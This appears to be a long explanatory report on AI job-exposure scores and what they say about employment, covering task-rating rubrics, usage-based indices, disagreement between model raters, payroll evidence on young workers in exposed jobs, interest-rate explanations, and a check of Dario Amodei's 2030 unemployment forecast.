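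The number of tellers later fell from about 600,000 in the late 2000s to about 350,000 in the early 2020s. Cash machines had made each branch cheaper to run, and growth in the number of branches had protected teller jobs. Then online and mobile banking gave customers less reason to visit, and banks closed branches. The financial crisis and bank mergers also contributed.

The original prediction was wrong for about thirty years, then became partly right because of a different technology. Someone who became a teller at 18 in 1980 would have been in her mid-forties when the decline began, while someone who started in 2008 would have faced it almost immediately. Frey and Osborne gave tellers a score of 0.98 in 2013, but the decline had already begun, as it had for telemarketers.

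## Scores of how much of a job language models can do

Most current lists of jobs exposed to AI come from scores that researchers have produced since ChatGPT's release. The researchers rate thousands of single tasks by how much a language model could speed them up, then average the ratings for each occupation, whereas Frey and Osborne rated whole occupations. The most widely used scores come from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), a paper by researchers at OpenAI and two other institutions that *Science* published in 2024. The title is a pun because the paper argues that language models are a general-purpose technology, like the steam engine, which economists also abbreviate as GPT.

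### How the researchers rated 19,000 tasks

Eloundou and colleagues took 19,265 task descriptions from O*NET and wrote a rubric for rating them. Raters imagined a worker of average skill with a laptop and the most powerful OpenAI model of the time, which could take in about 2,000 words and had no information about the past year. They judged whether the model would let the worker finish the task in half the time or less, with a result the recipient would find just as good.

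| Label | Meaning | Examples from the rubric |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | The model does not halve the time, or the result is worse | Repairing faulty products |
| E1 | A chatbot alone halves the time | Translating, editing or summarising text |
| E2 | A chatbot is not enough, but extra software built on it would halve the time | Negotiating contracts; prescribing allergy medicine |

Tasks that needed a lot of in-person contact counted as E0. Tasks that needed a system that handles images had their own label, which the researchers merged with E2 for the analysis. They call the 50% threshold somewhat arbitrary.

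An occupation's score is the share of its tasks labelled E1 plus half the share labelled E2. The half weight allows for the investment that the extra software would need. Suppose a job has ten equally important tasks, of which two are E1, four are E2 and four are E0. Its score is 20% plus half of 40%, or 40%. The score would be 20% if only the E1 tasks counted and 60% if the E2 tasks counted in full.

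People and GPT-4 labelled the tasks separately. The researchers rated the clearly physical activities themselves, and contractors who had already reviewed the output of OpenAI's models rated the rest. The contractors knew language models well but came from few occupations, which the paper calls a fundamental limitation.

People and GPT-4 agreed on about 81% of tasks when the only question was whether a chatbot alone was enough. Each marked only about 15% of tasks as E1, so they would have agreed about three quarters of the time even if they had picked those tasks at random. The correlation between their labels was 0.22, compared with 0.59 for the half-weight score. The two sets of labels matched better for whole occupations, where errors on single tasks partly cancel out.

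### One set of labels, three headline figures

With the half weight, about 80% of American workers were in occupations with at least 10% of their tasks exposed, and about 19% were in occupations with at least 50% exposed. Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Exposure Scores*, call this the most widely cited estimate of exposure. An occupation in which every task needs extra software scores exactly 50%, so its workers are included in the 19% even though a chatbot alone would not halve the time for any of their tasks.

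The half weight also greatly affects the total. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Who Counts as Exposed?*, recalculated the number of exposed workers from GPT-4's 2023 labels using other weights. The original paper gives similar alternatives for the human labels.

| Weight for tasks that need extra software | Workers in jobs at least half exposed, human labels | The same, GPT-4's labels |
|---|---|---|
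| None | 3% | 5.5 million (4%) |
| Half | 19% | 36.2 million (28%) |
| Full | 49% | 74.1 million (57%) |

Mouchel and colleagues argue that no data can settle which row is right, because the weight represents how much credit to give for software that does not exist yet. But some of that software now exists, so the half weight is out of date for some tasks. The 2023 rubric's examples of E2 included summarising documents longer than 2,000 words and looking up recent facts on the internet, and ordinary chatbots now do both.

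Eloundou and colleagues write in their abstract, "We do not make predictions about the development or adoption timeline". Their scores also include no estimate of job losses, so only the rank test applies.

### How the ranking changed after 2013

Some jobs that looked safest from automation in 2013 now score near the top for how much of the work language models can do, and some that looked very likely to be automated score at the bottom.

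| Occupation | Frey and Osborne, 2013 | Share of tasks exposed, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Writers and authors | 0.038 | 82.5% (human labels) |
| Public relations specialists | Low risk | 80.6% (human labels) |
| Mathematicians | Low risk | 100% (GPT-4's labels) |
| Proofreaders | 0.84 | 95.5% (GPT-4's labels) |
| Roofers' helpers | 0.72 | 0% (both) |
| Dishwashers | Labelled fully automatable | 0% (both) |

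Thirty-four occupations have no exposed tasks, including dishwashers, roofers' helpers, stonemasons, motorcycle mechanics and athletes. These scores cover only what language models can do, whereas the 2013 scores covered any technology, including robots. A score of 0% therefore does not mean that a dishwasher's job is safe from other machines.

In two of their three sets of ratings, Eloundou and colleagues found that occupations with the highest 2013 scores had exposure three or four percentage points lower than those with the lowest, after allowing for pay and several other measures. That is closer to no relationship than to a reversal, because office work with text, such as proofreading, scored high both times. Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, likewise found no positive relationship between his new index and those made before language models.

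In the OECD's 2018 estimates, risk fell steadily as education rose, but in the 2023 scores, exposure rose with education. Based on human labels, average exposure was 10% in occupations that need no formal qualification, 20% in those that need a high school diploma and 47% in those that need a bachelor's degree. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that measures from many studies also show high exposure in high-wage jobs. They classed 8.5% of women's jobs in rich countries as highly exposed, compared with 3.9% of men's.

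This pattern may reveal little about AI in particular. Rai finds in a 2026 working paper that GPT-4's scores and another widely cited index largely measure how much a job involves thinking rather than manual work. Coelli and Borland raised a similar objection to the 2013 scores.

### Scores built from real conversations

Two AI companies have since built scores from records of how people use their chatbots. *Working with AI* (Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) used 200,000 American conversations with Microsoft's Copilot from January to September 2024. A language model matched each conversation to a list of 332 work activities, such as responding to customer inquiries, separately for what the user wanted and what the AI did. If a user asks how to fix a leaking tap, the user's goal is to repair it and the AI's action is to explain how.

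For each activity in an occupation, the researchers multiplied three numbers:

1. the activity's importance in the occupation;
2. the share of conversations in which the AI completed the user's task;
3. the share in which it could handle at least a moderate part of the activity.

Suppose answering customers makes up a quarter of a job, and the AI completes 80% of such requests and handles at least a moderate part of the work in 50% of them. The activity adds 0.25 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.10, to the score. Activities that make up less than 0.05% of Copilot use add nothing. The final score is the sum for all activities, averaged across the user side and the AI side. It depends heavily on the 0.05% cut-off, so it can be used to compare occupations but not to measure the share of a job that AI could do.

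Media and communication workers had one of the highest scores among occupational groups, at 0.38, and home health aides and nursing assistants had one of the lowest, at 0.04. The correlation with the 2023 scores was 0.73, which is good support for the earlier ranking because the two sets of scores came from such different data. The correlation with pay was only 0.13. Tomlinson and colleagues gave large occupations more weight, which earlier studies did not always do, and that may explain part of the difference. Low-paid sales and customer service jobs also involve a lot of information work.

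Copilot's records do not include the user's occupation, so a tourist who uses it to translate a menu counts as evidence about translators, even if no translator has ever used the tool. The data are also two years old, and models have improved a lot since. Tomlinson and colleagues warn against inferring job losses or pay rises from their scores.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives more weight to whether AI replaces work or assists with it. *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (2025), the first paper in Anthropic's Economic Index series, sorted conversations by how the user and Claude divided the work. It counted a conversation as automation if the user handed over the whole task or only passed error messages back until the code ran, and as augmentation if the two worked on the task together or the user was learning. Augmentation made up 57% of conversations and automation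 43%. The true share of augmentation may be higher, because users can edit the result after leaving the chat.

Automation is much more common when businesses build Claude into their own software than when people use it through chat. Anthropic (2025) classed 77% of use through such software as automation and 12% as augmentation. These businesses usually want a finished result, so chat data alone would understate how often AI does a whole task.

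Anthropic's *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026) turned these records into a score for each occupation. A task counts only if it appears at least 100 times in work-related use and its 2023 rating is at least 0.5. It gets a value between 0.5 and 1, with higher values for use that looks more like automation. The occupation's score is the average of its tasks' values, weighted by the time each task takes.

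The 2023 labels predicted quite well what people would use Claude for. Tasks that a language model could speed up without extra software accounted for 68% of use, and tasks rated E0 for only 3%. But Anthropic's score counts only use on tasks that the 2023 labels rated at least 0.5, so the two measures are not independent. Only 7.6% of the tasks that Mouchel and colleagues could match had a value above zero. A zero can mean that AI doesn't help with a task, or that workers use another product, as many lawyers do.

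### The same rubric with different raters

For years, many studies that use exposure scores have relied on GPT-4's labels. *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?* (Yin, Vu and Persico, 2026) tested whether the choice of model matters by giving GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 the original rubric and the same task descriptions. Average exposure differed by a factor of 3.6, and agreement between models was as low as 57%.

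According to Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?*, average exposure ranged from 14% to 51% of a job's tasks, and the share of occupations at high risk ranged from 3% to 51%. The highest figures came from Claude and the lowest from Gemini. Yin's opinion article for IZA World of Labor, *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* (2026), gives the 14% and 51% as shares of occupations, but the working paper's abstract describes a difference in average exposure.

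The gaps were even wider for single occupations. The Financial Times' *Who decides which jobs AI will take?* reports that economists were 10% exposed in GPT-4's original ratings, just over 50% in GPT-5's and 80% in Claude's. Claude's ratings were also high for supervisors, from chief executives to factory foremen, while Gemini's were very low for the same jobs. A student interested in economics could find it near either end of a list, depending on which model produced the ratings.

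Part of the increase in scores since GPT-4 may be correct, because newer models can do more and their training data include evidence of it. But GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5 all came out in 2025, so progress cannot explain why they give different scores. The more likely reason is that the rubric is vague. For example, it doesn't specify how to judge whether software that drafts a manager's instructions has halved the time she needs to supervise people.

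The choice of rater also changed conclusions about employment. Yin and colleagues used each model's scores in the same analysis, which compares changes over time in more and less exposed groups. Across US counties, one set of scores gave a statistically significant negative effect of AI on employment, and another gave a positive effect that was not statistically significant. The estimates for individual workers had the same sign but differed in size by a factor of 2.4. In a companion paper, Yin and Burhan Ogut found that basing a usage score on a different AI platform could shift employment estimates by 42% to 93%.

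Yin and colleagues recommend that any study using AI-generated scores report results from several models. If an employment effect appears with all of them, it is much less likely to come from the choice of model. Yin told the Wall Street Journal that she would not change her job, or her child's degree subject, because of a single measure.

### How closely the indices agree

Other evidence makes the scores look more reliable. Schaal had language models rate O*NET tasks using a completely different prompt, which covered factors such as how much training data exists for a task and how much unwritten know-how it needs. His index still correlated at 0.72 with the 2023 scores, and ratings from the reasoning models he compared correlated above 0.8 with one another. He concludes that the method is remarkably robust.

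| Measures compared across occupations | Correlation |
|---|---|
| 2023 scores and the Copilot score | 0.73 |
| 2023 scores and Schaal's index | 0.72 |
| 2023 scores and Anthropic's usage score | 0.64 |
| Two older indices, one from patents and one from AI applications | 0.31 |

The share of variation that two measures have in common, which is the square of their correlation, is about 53% for the 2023 and Copilot scores but about 10% for the older pair, close to the 8% that Epoch AI found. The newer measures probably agree better because they all concern language models, and partly because they share O*NET's tasks and Anthropic's measure also uses the 2023 labels. Lund and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Frank and colleagues in which a decade of exposure scores had weak and sometimes negative correlations with one another.

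Schaal and Yin can both be right if models agree more about the order of occupations than about the level of exposure. But that can't fully explain the difference, because Northwestern University reports that the rankings in Yin's study barely matched either. The difference may also depend on which tasks count. Mouchel and colleagues had seven newer models rate the tasks and compared the resulting order of occupations with the 2023 one. The correlation was 0.92 when tasks that needed extra software counted half, but 0.54 when they counted for nothing. Yin says her results concern direct exposure, where agreement seems to be weakest.

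Even with a correlation of 0.92, single occupations can move a long way. These are the largest changes when Mouchel and colleagues adjusted their index to match observed use of Claude:

| Occupation | 2023 score | 2026 index |
|---|---|---|
| Court reporters | 0.96 | 0.21 |
| General paediatricians | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Market research analysts | 0.50 | 0.89 |
| Paralegals | 0.53 | 0.86 |

The Copilot measure, by contrast, gives legal support workers, who include paralegals, a score of 0.06, the same as building workers' helpers. A 17-year-old who looked up paralegals would find them near the top of the 2026 index, well above average in the 2023 scores, and in one of the least exposed groups in the Copilot measure.

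Mouchel and colleagues also changed the prompt the models used to rate tasks. When it included news and research, facts about the workplace, and an instruction to split the task into steps, the number of workers in jobs scoring above 0.5 fell from 49.9 million to 30.1 million.

Actual use of AI offers a partial check on the ratings. The Financial Times reports that GPT-4's original ratings match usage better than those of the newer models in Yin's study, though part of that match is automatic if the comparison used Anthropic's score. Mouchel and colleagues took only the tasks that the 2023 labels rate as feasible and tested how well each set of ratings identified the ones people used Claude for. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the 2023 labels scored 0.54 and the newer models scored between 0.64 and 0.67. The original labels therefore separate desk work from manual work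 well, but barely help identify which desk tasks people have started to give to AI.

To handle the disagreement, the Bureau of Labor Statistics combined five sources into four AI exposure bands. Three are theoretical scores, including the 2023 one, and two are the Copilot and Anthropic usage measures. The bureau converted each source to a ranking, took the middle rank among the theoretical scores and among the usage measures, and grouped occupations with similar results. Using rankings removes the disagreement about levels, and taking the middle rank reduces the influence of any one model. But the bands are relative, so they would look much the same whether AI could do 10% or 60% of all work.

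### What a task list leaves out

Lund and colleagues, researchers at the AI company Cohere, identify three limits of the 2023 scores. The scores describe the models of early 2023. They also describe American jobs, so researchers in Denmark and Britain have had to convert them to their own occupational categories, with some loss each time. And they treat a job as a list of separate tasks, which leaves out judgement, trust and the connections between tasks. In Yin's replication, scores differed most between models for supervisors and for jobs that mix mental and physical work, where a list of tasks describes the job least well. Eloundou and colleagues had acknowledged all three limits, but Lund and colleagues found that policy reports often omit these warnings when they reuse the scores.

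One remedy is to test AI on real work instead of rating descriptions of it. The Remote Labor Index, which Lund and colleagues describe, tests AI agents on actual freelance projects. When it was released in 2025, the best agents completed 2.5% of the projects to an acceptable standard. Models have advanced a great deal since then, but researchers can repeat the test with each new one.

*Estimating AI exposure is useful for research*, from the Washington think tank Equitable Growth, calls exposure scores "conjecture" rather than measurements. That is too harsh on the usage scores, which record what people do with language models, but it is fair for any claim about what will happen to jobs.

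OpenAI now considers exposure alone too crude to show which jobs AI will disrupt first. *The AI jobs transition framework* (Richmond, 2026) also takes into account whether the work needs a human for legal, personal or physical reasons, and whether customers would buy much more if the price fell. Court reporters, for example, are among the most exposed occupations on some measures, but in most American jurisdictions the law requires a person to certify the transcript.

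| Richmond's group | Share of US jobs |
|---|---|
| Higher risk of automation in the short term | 18% |
| People still needed, but perhaps fewer of them | 24% |
| Could grow because of AI | 12% |
| Less change in the short term | 46% |

Richmond says that these are not forecasts of job losses. The additional questions are the right ones, since they cover the demand response and the rules that kept radiologists employed. But GPT-5.4 generated the answers about whether a job needs a human and how strongly demand would respond to a 10% fall in price. It put the price elasticity for teachers at 0.3 to 0.45, while a study of Wisconsin teachers estimated 0.72. Richmond calls the elasticities rough indicators, and nobody has yet published a test of whether another model would sort the jobs into the same four groups.

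## Employment in exposed jobs since late 2022

Only the rank test applies to exposure scores, and there are now almost four years of data since ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Across the whole American workforce, the scores have predicted very little. Among people in their early twenties, employment in high-scoring jobs has fallen well behind, but part of that decline began before ChatGPT, and economists disagree about how much of it AI caused.

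### The Stanford payroll study

The best-known evidence comes from Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, a Stanford study first released in August 2025 and revised a year later. They used records from ADP, which runs payroll for firms with more than 26 million American workers. Their main sample follows the same firms every month from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees. They matched job titles to occupations, sorted the occupations into five groups using GPT-4's 2023 exposure labels, and tracked how many people worked in each group.

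| US workers in the ADP sample | Change in employment, November 2022 to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| All workers | about +6% |
| All workers in the most exposed fifth of jobs | about +4% |
| Workers aged 35 to 40 | +11% |
| Workers aged 22 to 25 | −2% |
| Aged 22 to 25, two most exposed fifths | −11% |
| Aged 22 to 25, three least exposed fifths | +10% |

The first two rows apply the rank test to the whole workforce. Employment in the most exposed jobs grew more slowly than average, as the scores would suggest, but only by two percentage points. Brynjolfsson and colleagues conclude that AI has not caused widespread job losses. Among people aged 35 to 49, employment in the two most exposed fifths of jobs grew by about 10%.

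The headline figure of 19% comes from the last two rows. For every 100 young workers in each group in November 2022, there were 89 in exposed jobs and 110 in other jobs by June 2026. If exposed jobs had kept pace with the others, they would also have had 110. Since 89 is about 81% of 110, employment in exposed jobs was about 19% lower than it would have been.

The 19% gap combines an 11% fall in the number of young people employed in exposed jobs with growth in other jobs. It does not mean that 19% of young people in exposed jobs lost them. Some of the growth may come from people who would otherwise have taken exposed jobs. A graduate who takes a warehouse job instead of becoming a junior programmer lowers employment in exposed jobs and raises it elsewhere, so the gap counts her twice.

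However, the group is large. About 57% of the 22- to 25-year-olds in the sample worked in the two most exposed fifths of occupations in November 2022. The gap is also growing. It was 15% on the same measure in July 2025.

### Fewer hires, and mostly where AI replaces tasks

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the rate at which people leave their jobs has fallen everywhere since 2022, and that among young workers it fell at least as much in the most exposed jobs as in the least exposed. Slower hiring therefore explains the gap in young workers' employment between the two groups. Exposed jobs have become harder for school leavers to get, but young people who already have one are no more likely than before to lose it.

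The Stanford researchers also sorted occupations by how much of their Claude use Anthropic had classed as automation or as augmentation. Employment of young workers fell where automation was most common and was flat or rising where augmentation was most common. After accounting for augmentation and overall use, they found that a one-standard-deviation increase in automation went with a fall of about 10% in the employment of 22- to 25-year-olds. The same increase went with almost no change for workers over 50.

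This is the study's best evidence that AI is involved, because a general slump in office hiring would not obviously depend on how people use Claude. But it rests on one company's chat records, and when the researchers repeated the analysis with later records, the results for augmentation became mixed.

The researchers suggest that beginners suffer most because language models are good at codified knowledge, the sort that people learn from textbooks and written procedures. New graduates have mostly this kind of knowledge, while experienced workers also have tacit knowledge, which comes from practice. Employment of young workers did grow more slowly in occupations that rely on codified knowledge, but the pattern is not statistically significant once the researchers control for the share of workers in each occupation who have degrees.

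Pay has changed much less than employment. Changes in base salary differ little by age or exposure, but the data leave out bonuses and shares, which matter most in highly paid exposed jobs.

### The study's weak points

Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their results as early indicators and not as estimates of what AI caused. They name several problems themselves.

Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds grew about 18 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. The most serious objection to attributing this gap to exposure is that differences in education may explain much of it. When the researchers compared occupations with similar shares of graduates, the gap halved to about 9 points. In another version of the sample, it fell from 19 points to 6, and the remaining 6 points could be due to chance.

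Which number is better depends on why graduates are struggling. If the pandemic damaged their education, or employers have become less keen to hire graduates for some other reason, the smaller number is closer to AI's effect. If AI replaces the kind of knowledge that degrees provide, allowing for education removes part of the effect the researchers are trying to measure. There is some evidence that the problem is not limited to graduates, because among occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have a degree, employment of young workers also fell in the most exposed jobs and grew in the least exposed.

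Another problem is that exposed and unexposed jobs were already moving apart before ChatGPT. Early in the pandemic, young workers' employment in exposed jobs, relative to unexposed jobs, rose about 13 points above its 2018–19 level. It has since fallen about 30 points. Roughly 13 of those points reversed the pandemic gain, which was gone by about November 2022. The other 17 took it below its pre-pandemic level, so a return to normal cannot explain them.

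The gap is also much smaller in national data. From 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was only about 2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government household survey, compared with 13 points in the payroll data. The 2-point gap could be due to chance. The two sources show similar gaps in professional, information and financial services, at 21 and 23 points, but they differ in education, health care and public administration, where the survey shows young people in exposed jobs doing much better than those in unexposed ones. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey may explain part of this difference. A student who hopes to work in a bank or a consultancy therefore has more reason to take the gap seriously than one who wants an office job in a hospital.

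Earlier versions of the study led with falls of 13% and then 16%, which came from comparing young workers with others in the same firm. That method removes the effect of a firm doing badly for reasons unrelated to AI. The 2026 revision leads with the simpler comparison, which needs no statistical model but does not remove those effects. The researchers' summary, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), reports that after improvements to the data, the within-firm estimates still point the same way but depend more on technical choices.

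### Whether the decline began before ChatGPT

If AI caused the weak hiring, hiring should have weakened after firms got access to AI. Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), in *Looking for the Ladder*, argue that it weakened before then. They are economists at Google, which sells AI, so they have an interest in the answer, but they draw on 238 million US job adverts. Vacancies in the most exposed fifth of occupations peaked in March and April 2022, more than six months before ChatGPT came out, and fell sharply for the rest of the year.

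The early part of the decline also came quickly. Almost half of the fall that the first Stanford paper reported for young software engineers and customer service workers had happened by June 2023, only three months after OpenAI let other companies build ChatGPT into their software. Even at the end of 2023, fewer than 10% of large firms planned to use AI to produce goods or services in the next six months.

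Iscenko and Curto Millet blame interest rates instead. In March 2022, just as the adverts peaked, the US Federal Reserve began its fastest series of rate increases in forty years. They argue that information, finance, and professional and technical services are especially sensitive to the cost of borrowing. About 38% of workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations work in these industries, compared with under 2% in the least exposed fifth.

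They also show how a general hiring freeze can look like a problem specific to the young. Imagine an occupation with 100 workers of each age from 22 to 65, where nobody is hired or dismissed for a year. By the end of the year, the group aged 22 to 25 has shrunk from 400 people to 300, because no new 22-year-olds have arrived. The group aged 26 to 29 is still 400, because last year's 25-year-olds have replaced the people who turned 30. Employment in the youngest group has fallen by a quarter, although employers treated every age the same. Consistent with this, adverts for junior and senior posts in exposed occupations fell at about the same rate.

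The arithmetic explains why a hiring freeze affects young workers most, but not why hiring fell more in exposed occupations. The argument works only if interest rates or something else affected those occupations in particular.

*AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) found a similar timing in different data. It used unemployment insurance records to calculate how likely workers in 22 broad occupational groups were to be claiming benefits. Workers in exposed groups such as computing are normally much less likely to claim than construction workers. That gap started to shrink in early 2022, and after ChatGPT's release the likelihood of claiming in exposed groups levelled off instead of rising faster.

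Frank and colleagues then tested the interest rate explanation. Exposed workers appear to do much worse after ChatGPT's release when their model leaves out interest rates, but almost all of that difference disappears when the model lets the effect of exposure vary with the interest rate.

However, unemployment insurance mostly covers people who have lost a job, so it misses graduates who never got one. To study those graduates, Frank and colleagues used about 10.6 million LinkedIn profiles. The classes of 2021 and 2022 were already getting fewer exposed jobs than earlier classes before ChatGPT appeared. They were also getting fewer highly paid jobs, which suggests a bad market for graduates in general. But the profiles record jobs only up to December 2024, and the Stanford gap has kept widening since then.

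One of their results does fit the AI explanation. Graduates who entered more exposed occupations earned a premium before ChatGPT, and that premium was about 70% smaller afterwards. But graduates whose courses covered more of the skills that language models have found their first job slightly faster after ChatGPT. This is weak support for any particular degree, because the effects are small, the syllabi date from 2017 or earlier, and students choose their own courses. It is still evidence against the idea that learning to write or program has become useless.

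### The Stanford reply

In February 2026 the Stanford researchers answered the point about interest rates in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*. Using a published measure of how strongly employment in each occupation reacts to interest rates, they found that exposed occupations react less than average. Construction, for example, is very sensitive to interest rates and barely exposed to language models. In the August revision, allowing for this measure left the gap at 18 points. The measure uses data from before 2020 and mostly captures effects on industries that make goods, so it may miss how the 2022 rate increases affected office work.

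The end of the period is better evidence than the beginning because interest rates peaked and then fell. If high rates alone had caused the gap, young workers in exposed jobs should then have started catching up, but the gap kept widening until at least June 2026. The gap also remains when the researchers leave out technology firms and computer occupations, so it is not just a correction after technology companies hired too many people in the pandemic.

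The researchers also conceded that when they compared workers within the same firm, the decline became statistically significant only in 2024, so other causes probably explain at least part of the earlier fall. This weakens the original claim that the decline began with ChatGPT, but it makes AI a more plausible cause of the later decline, since few firms were using AI seriously in 2023.

The early start is therefore good evidence that AI did not begin the decline, but much weaker evidence about why it has continued. A Swedish analysis in ProMarket, an economics publication, used the seven months between the central bank's first rate increase in April 2022 and ChatGPT's release to separate the effects of interest rates and ChatGPT. It found little evidence that ChatGPT contributed to the fall in job adverts, but this too mainly tests how the decline began.

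### Similar gaps after earlier recessions

Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, checked the pattern in government records of employment by industry, which are not limited to firms that use ADP. Across 21 states, employment of 22- to 24-year-olds fell by about 13% in exposed industries and rose by about 9% in the others between the year to September 2022 and the end of 2025. These figures are close to Stanford's 11% and 10%, although Meng and Chen sorted workers by industry, not by occupation.

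Meng and Chen then subtracted the same comparison for workers aged 35 to 44, which left young workers in exposed industries about 16% behind. They repeated the calculation for the 2001 and 2008–09 recessions and their aftermath and found gaps of about 15% and 18%. Gaps of this size therefore opened twice when firms cut back on hiring, long before generative AI.

In the earlier recessions, however, exposed industries shed older workers as well as younger ones, whereas since 2022 their employment of older workers has held steady or grown slightly. We would expect this if firms were using AI to do junior work, but it could also happen if firms kept their existing staff and simply stopped recruiting.

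The evidence also depends on how the data are analyzed. When Meng and Chen shuffled the exposure labels among industries in the same broad sector, about 12% of the shuffles produced a gap as large as the real one. In the monthly household survey up to September 2026, they found young workers about 12% behind using one method, but only 2% behind, and possibly not behind at all, using another.

### Studies that disagree

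Two studies used that same household survey, the Current Population Survey, and reached opposite conclusions about AI and unemployment. Eckhardt and Goldschlag (2025) wrote *AI and Jobs: The Final Word (Until the Next One)* for the Economic Innovation Group, a Washington think tank that also published the Google economists' paper. Between 2022 and early 2025, unemployment rose by 0.30 percentage points among the most exposed fifth of workers and by 0.94 points among the least exposed. Exposed workers were not leaving the labour force or moving into less exposed occupations more often than before. Unemployment rose slightly for young workers and recent graduates, whether or not their jobs were exposed.

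Eckhardt and Goldschlag repeated this with five exposure measures and got broadly similar results. However, two measures that rely on ratings by language models showed small relative rises in unemployment among exposed workers, of 0.2 and 0.3 percentage points.

Dominski and Lee (2025), in *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes*, asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet what percentage of each task AI could do at five stages of its development, from older machine learning to AI agents. Between the winters of 2022–23 and 2024–25, occupations whose exposure rose more lost employment, and their workers had higher unemployment and shorter hours. The effects were strongest for people under 30 and over 50.

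The results for people under 30 agree with Stanford's, but those for people over 50 do not, because Stanford's payroll data show no gap for that group. One reason may be the size of the household survey, which interviews too few people to give reliable figures for many single occupations. Dominski and Lee had to drop the smallest ones. The studies also use different exposure scores, and in Yin and colleagues' tests, changing the score was enough to change the results.

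Unemployment figures are also poor at detecting the problem that the Stanford study describes. The survey assigns unemployed people to the occupation of their last job, so a graduate who has never worked is not assigned to any occupation. If firms stop hiring junior accountants, the unemployment rate for accountants may not change.

The most careful evidence against a large effect comes from Denmark. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) asked workers whether they used AI instead of assuming that exposed workers did. They surveyed 25,000 workers in 7,000 workplaces and 11 exposed occupations in late 2023 and 2024, and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. A later version of the paper, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, reports no effect on earnings or hours two years after ChatGPT's release, with enough precision to rule out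 effects larger than 2%. Humlum and Vestergaard report the same for early-career jobs and for workplaces that had invested heavily in AI.

The content of the work did change. Employers added tasks such as checking AI output, and some AI users moved to better-paid occupations. Iscenko and Curto Millet point out that young Danes' employment also fell in exposed occupations, but the fall was not linked to whether their employer used AI. Comparing workers by their employer's AI use is a stronger test than comparing exposed with unexposed jobs, because it separates AI use from other differences between occupations such as accounting and roofing. The main weakness is that the results stop at about the end of 2024, when, on the Stanford researchers' own within-firm estimates, the American decline was only beginning.

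Studies of American and British firms are less reassuring. Frank and colleagues describe American research that compared firms advertising for generative AI specialists with firms that did not. From 2023, junior employment fell at the firms that advertised, relative to the others, although it had already stopped growing in mid-2022. British firms with high AI exposure have slowed hiring, particularly for junior posts, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

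French research cited by Meng and Chen found that fewer young people were getting permanent contracts in highly exposed jobs, but also that fewer of those contracts were ending. This matches the American pattern, in which getting hired has become harder but workers are no more likely to be pushed out. It also suggests that AI is not simply replacing staff, because firms that wanted fewer junior workers could have let more of them go.

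Brookings reviewed much of this research in 2026 and judged it inconclusive. It noted that since ChatGPT's release, the mix of occupations in the United States has changed about as fast as it did after office computers arrived in the mid-1980s and the commercial internet in the mid-1990s. Those earlier changes were eventually large but took years to appear. Brookings also warned against relying on companies' own explanations for layoffs, since a chief executive would rather blame AI than admit to hiring too many people.

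The gap for young American workers is therefore probably real, at least in office industries, and AI has probably caused some of it by now, though no study has convincingly measured how much. The exposure scores correctly predict the direction of employment changes for people at the start of their careers, but so far they have been almost no help in predicting changes for anyone over 30.

### Dario Amodei's forecast for 2030

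In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (28 May 2025), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push US unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. That period began in May 2026 and ends in May 2030.

So far unemployment has not risen toward the forecast level. It was 4.0% in November 2026 (Rainey, 2026, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*). The version of the forecast that predicted mass unemployment within a year was wrong, and it is too early to judge the five-year version.

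The 4.0% unemployment rate makes the job market look slightly better than it is. The rate fell in November because people left the labour force, and people who aren't looking for work don't count as unemployed. The labour force has shrunk by about a million in a year, but even if all of them had stayed and failed to find a job, the rate would be only about 4.6%. Reaching 10% by May 2030 would take roughly ten million more unemployed people. That is possible, since unemployment doubled from 5% to 10% in less than two years around the 2008 financial crisis, but nothing in the current figures suggests that such a rise has started.

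The claim about entry-level jobs is harder to check because no agency counts "entry-level white-collar jobs". The nearest substitute is the Stanford measure of employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed jobs, which the researchers update monthly. It has fallen by 11% since November 2022, and by 19% relative to other jobs. The relative gap grew by four points in the eleven months to June 2026. At that rate it would reach about 36% in May 2030. That would be very bad for young people but still short of half, so Amodei's forecast would come true only if the decline sped up, as he expects.

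Scoring Amodei's forecast in 2030 will still involve some judgement. He said that AI "could" do this, so he can say that he described a risk. Unemployment might also reach 10% because of an ordinary recession rather than AI. A fair test would require the job losses to be concentrated in white-collar work that AI can do.

Amodei has returned to the forecast several times since. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar bloodbath*, reports that Amodei called AI a general substitute for human labour in January 2026. In May he suggested that when AI does 90% of a job, people can spend all their time on the other 10% and produce far more. In June he argued again that lasting job losses might be built into the technology.

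His company's head of economics, Peter McCrory, disagrees about the timing. In July 2026 he wrote that AI had caused no material rise in unemployment, and that workers in jobs where Claude automates many tasks were not losing ground to other workers. He did not expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably by July 2027. But he found weaker hiring of young people in exposed jobs over the previous year.

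McCrory's forecast period therefore ends first, in the summer of 2027. A student who began a four-year degree in the autumn of 2026 will graduate at about the time Amodei's ends.

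## Career advice built on forecasts, and how students responded

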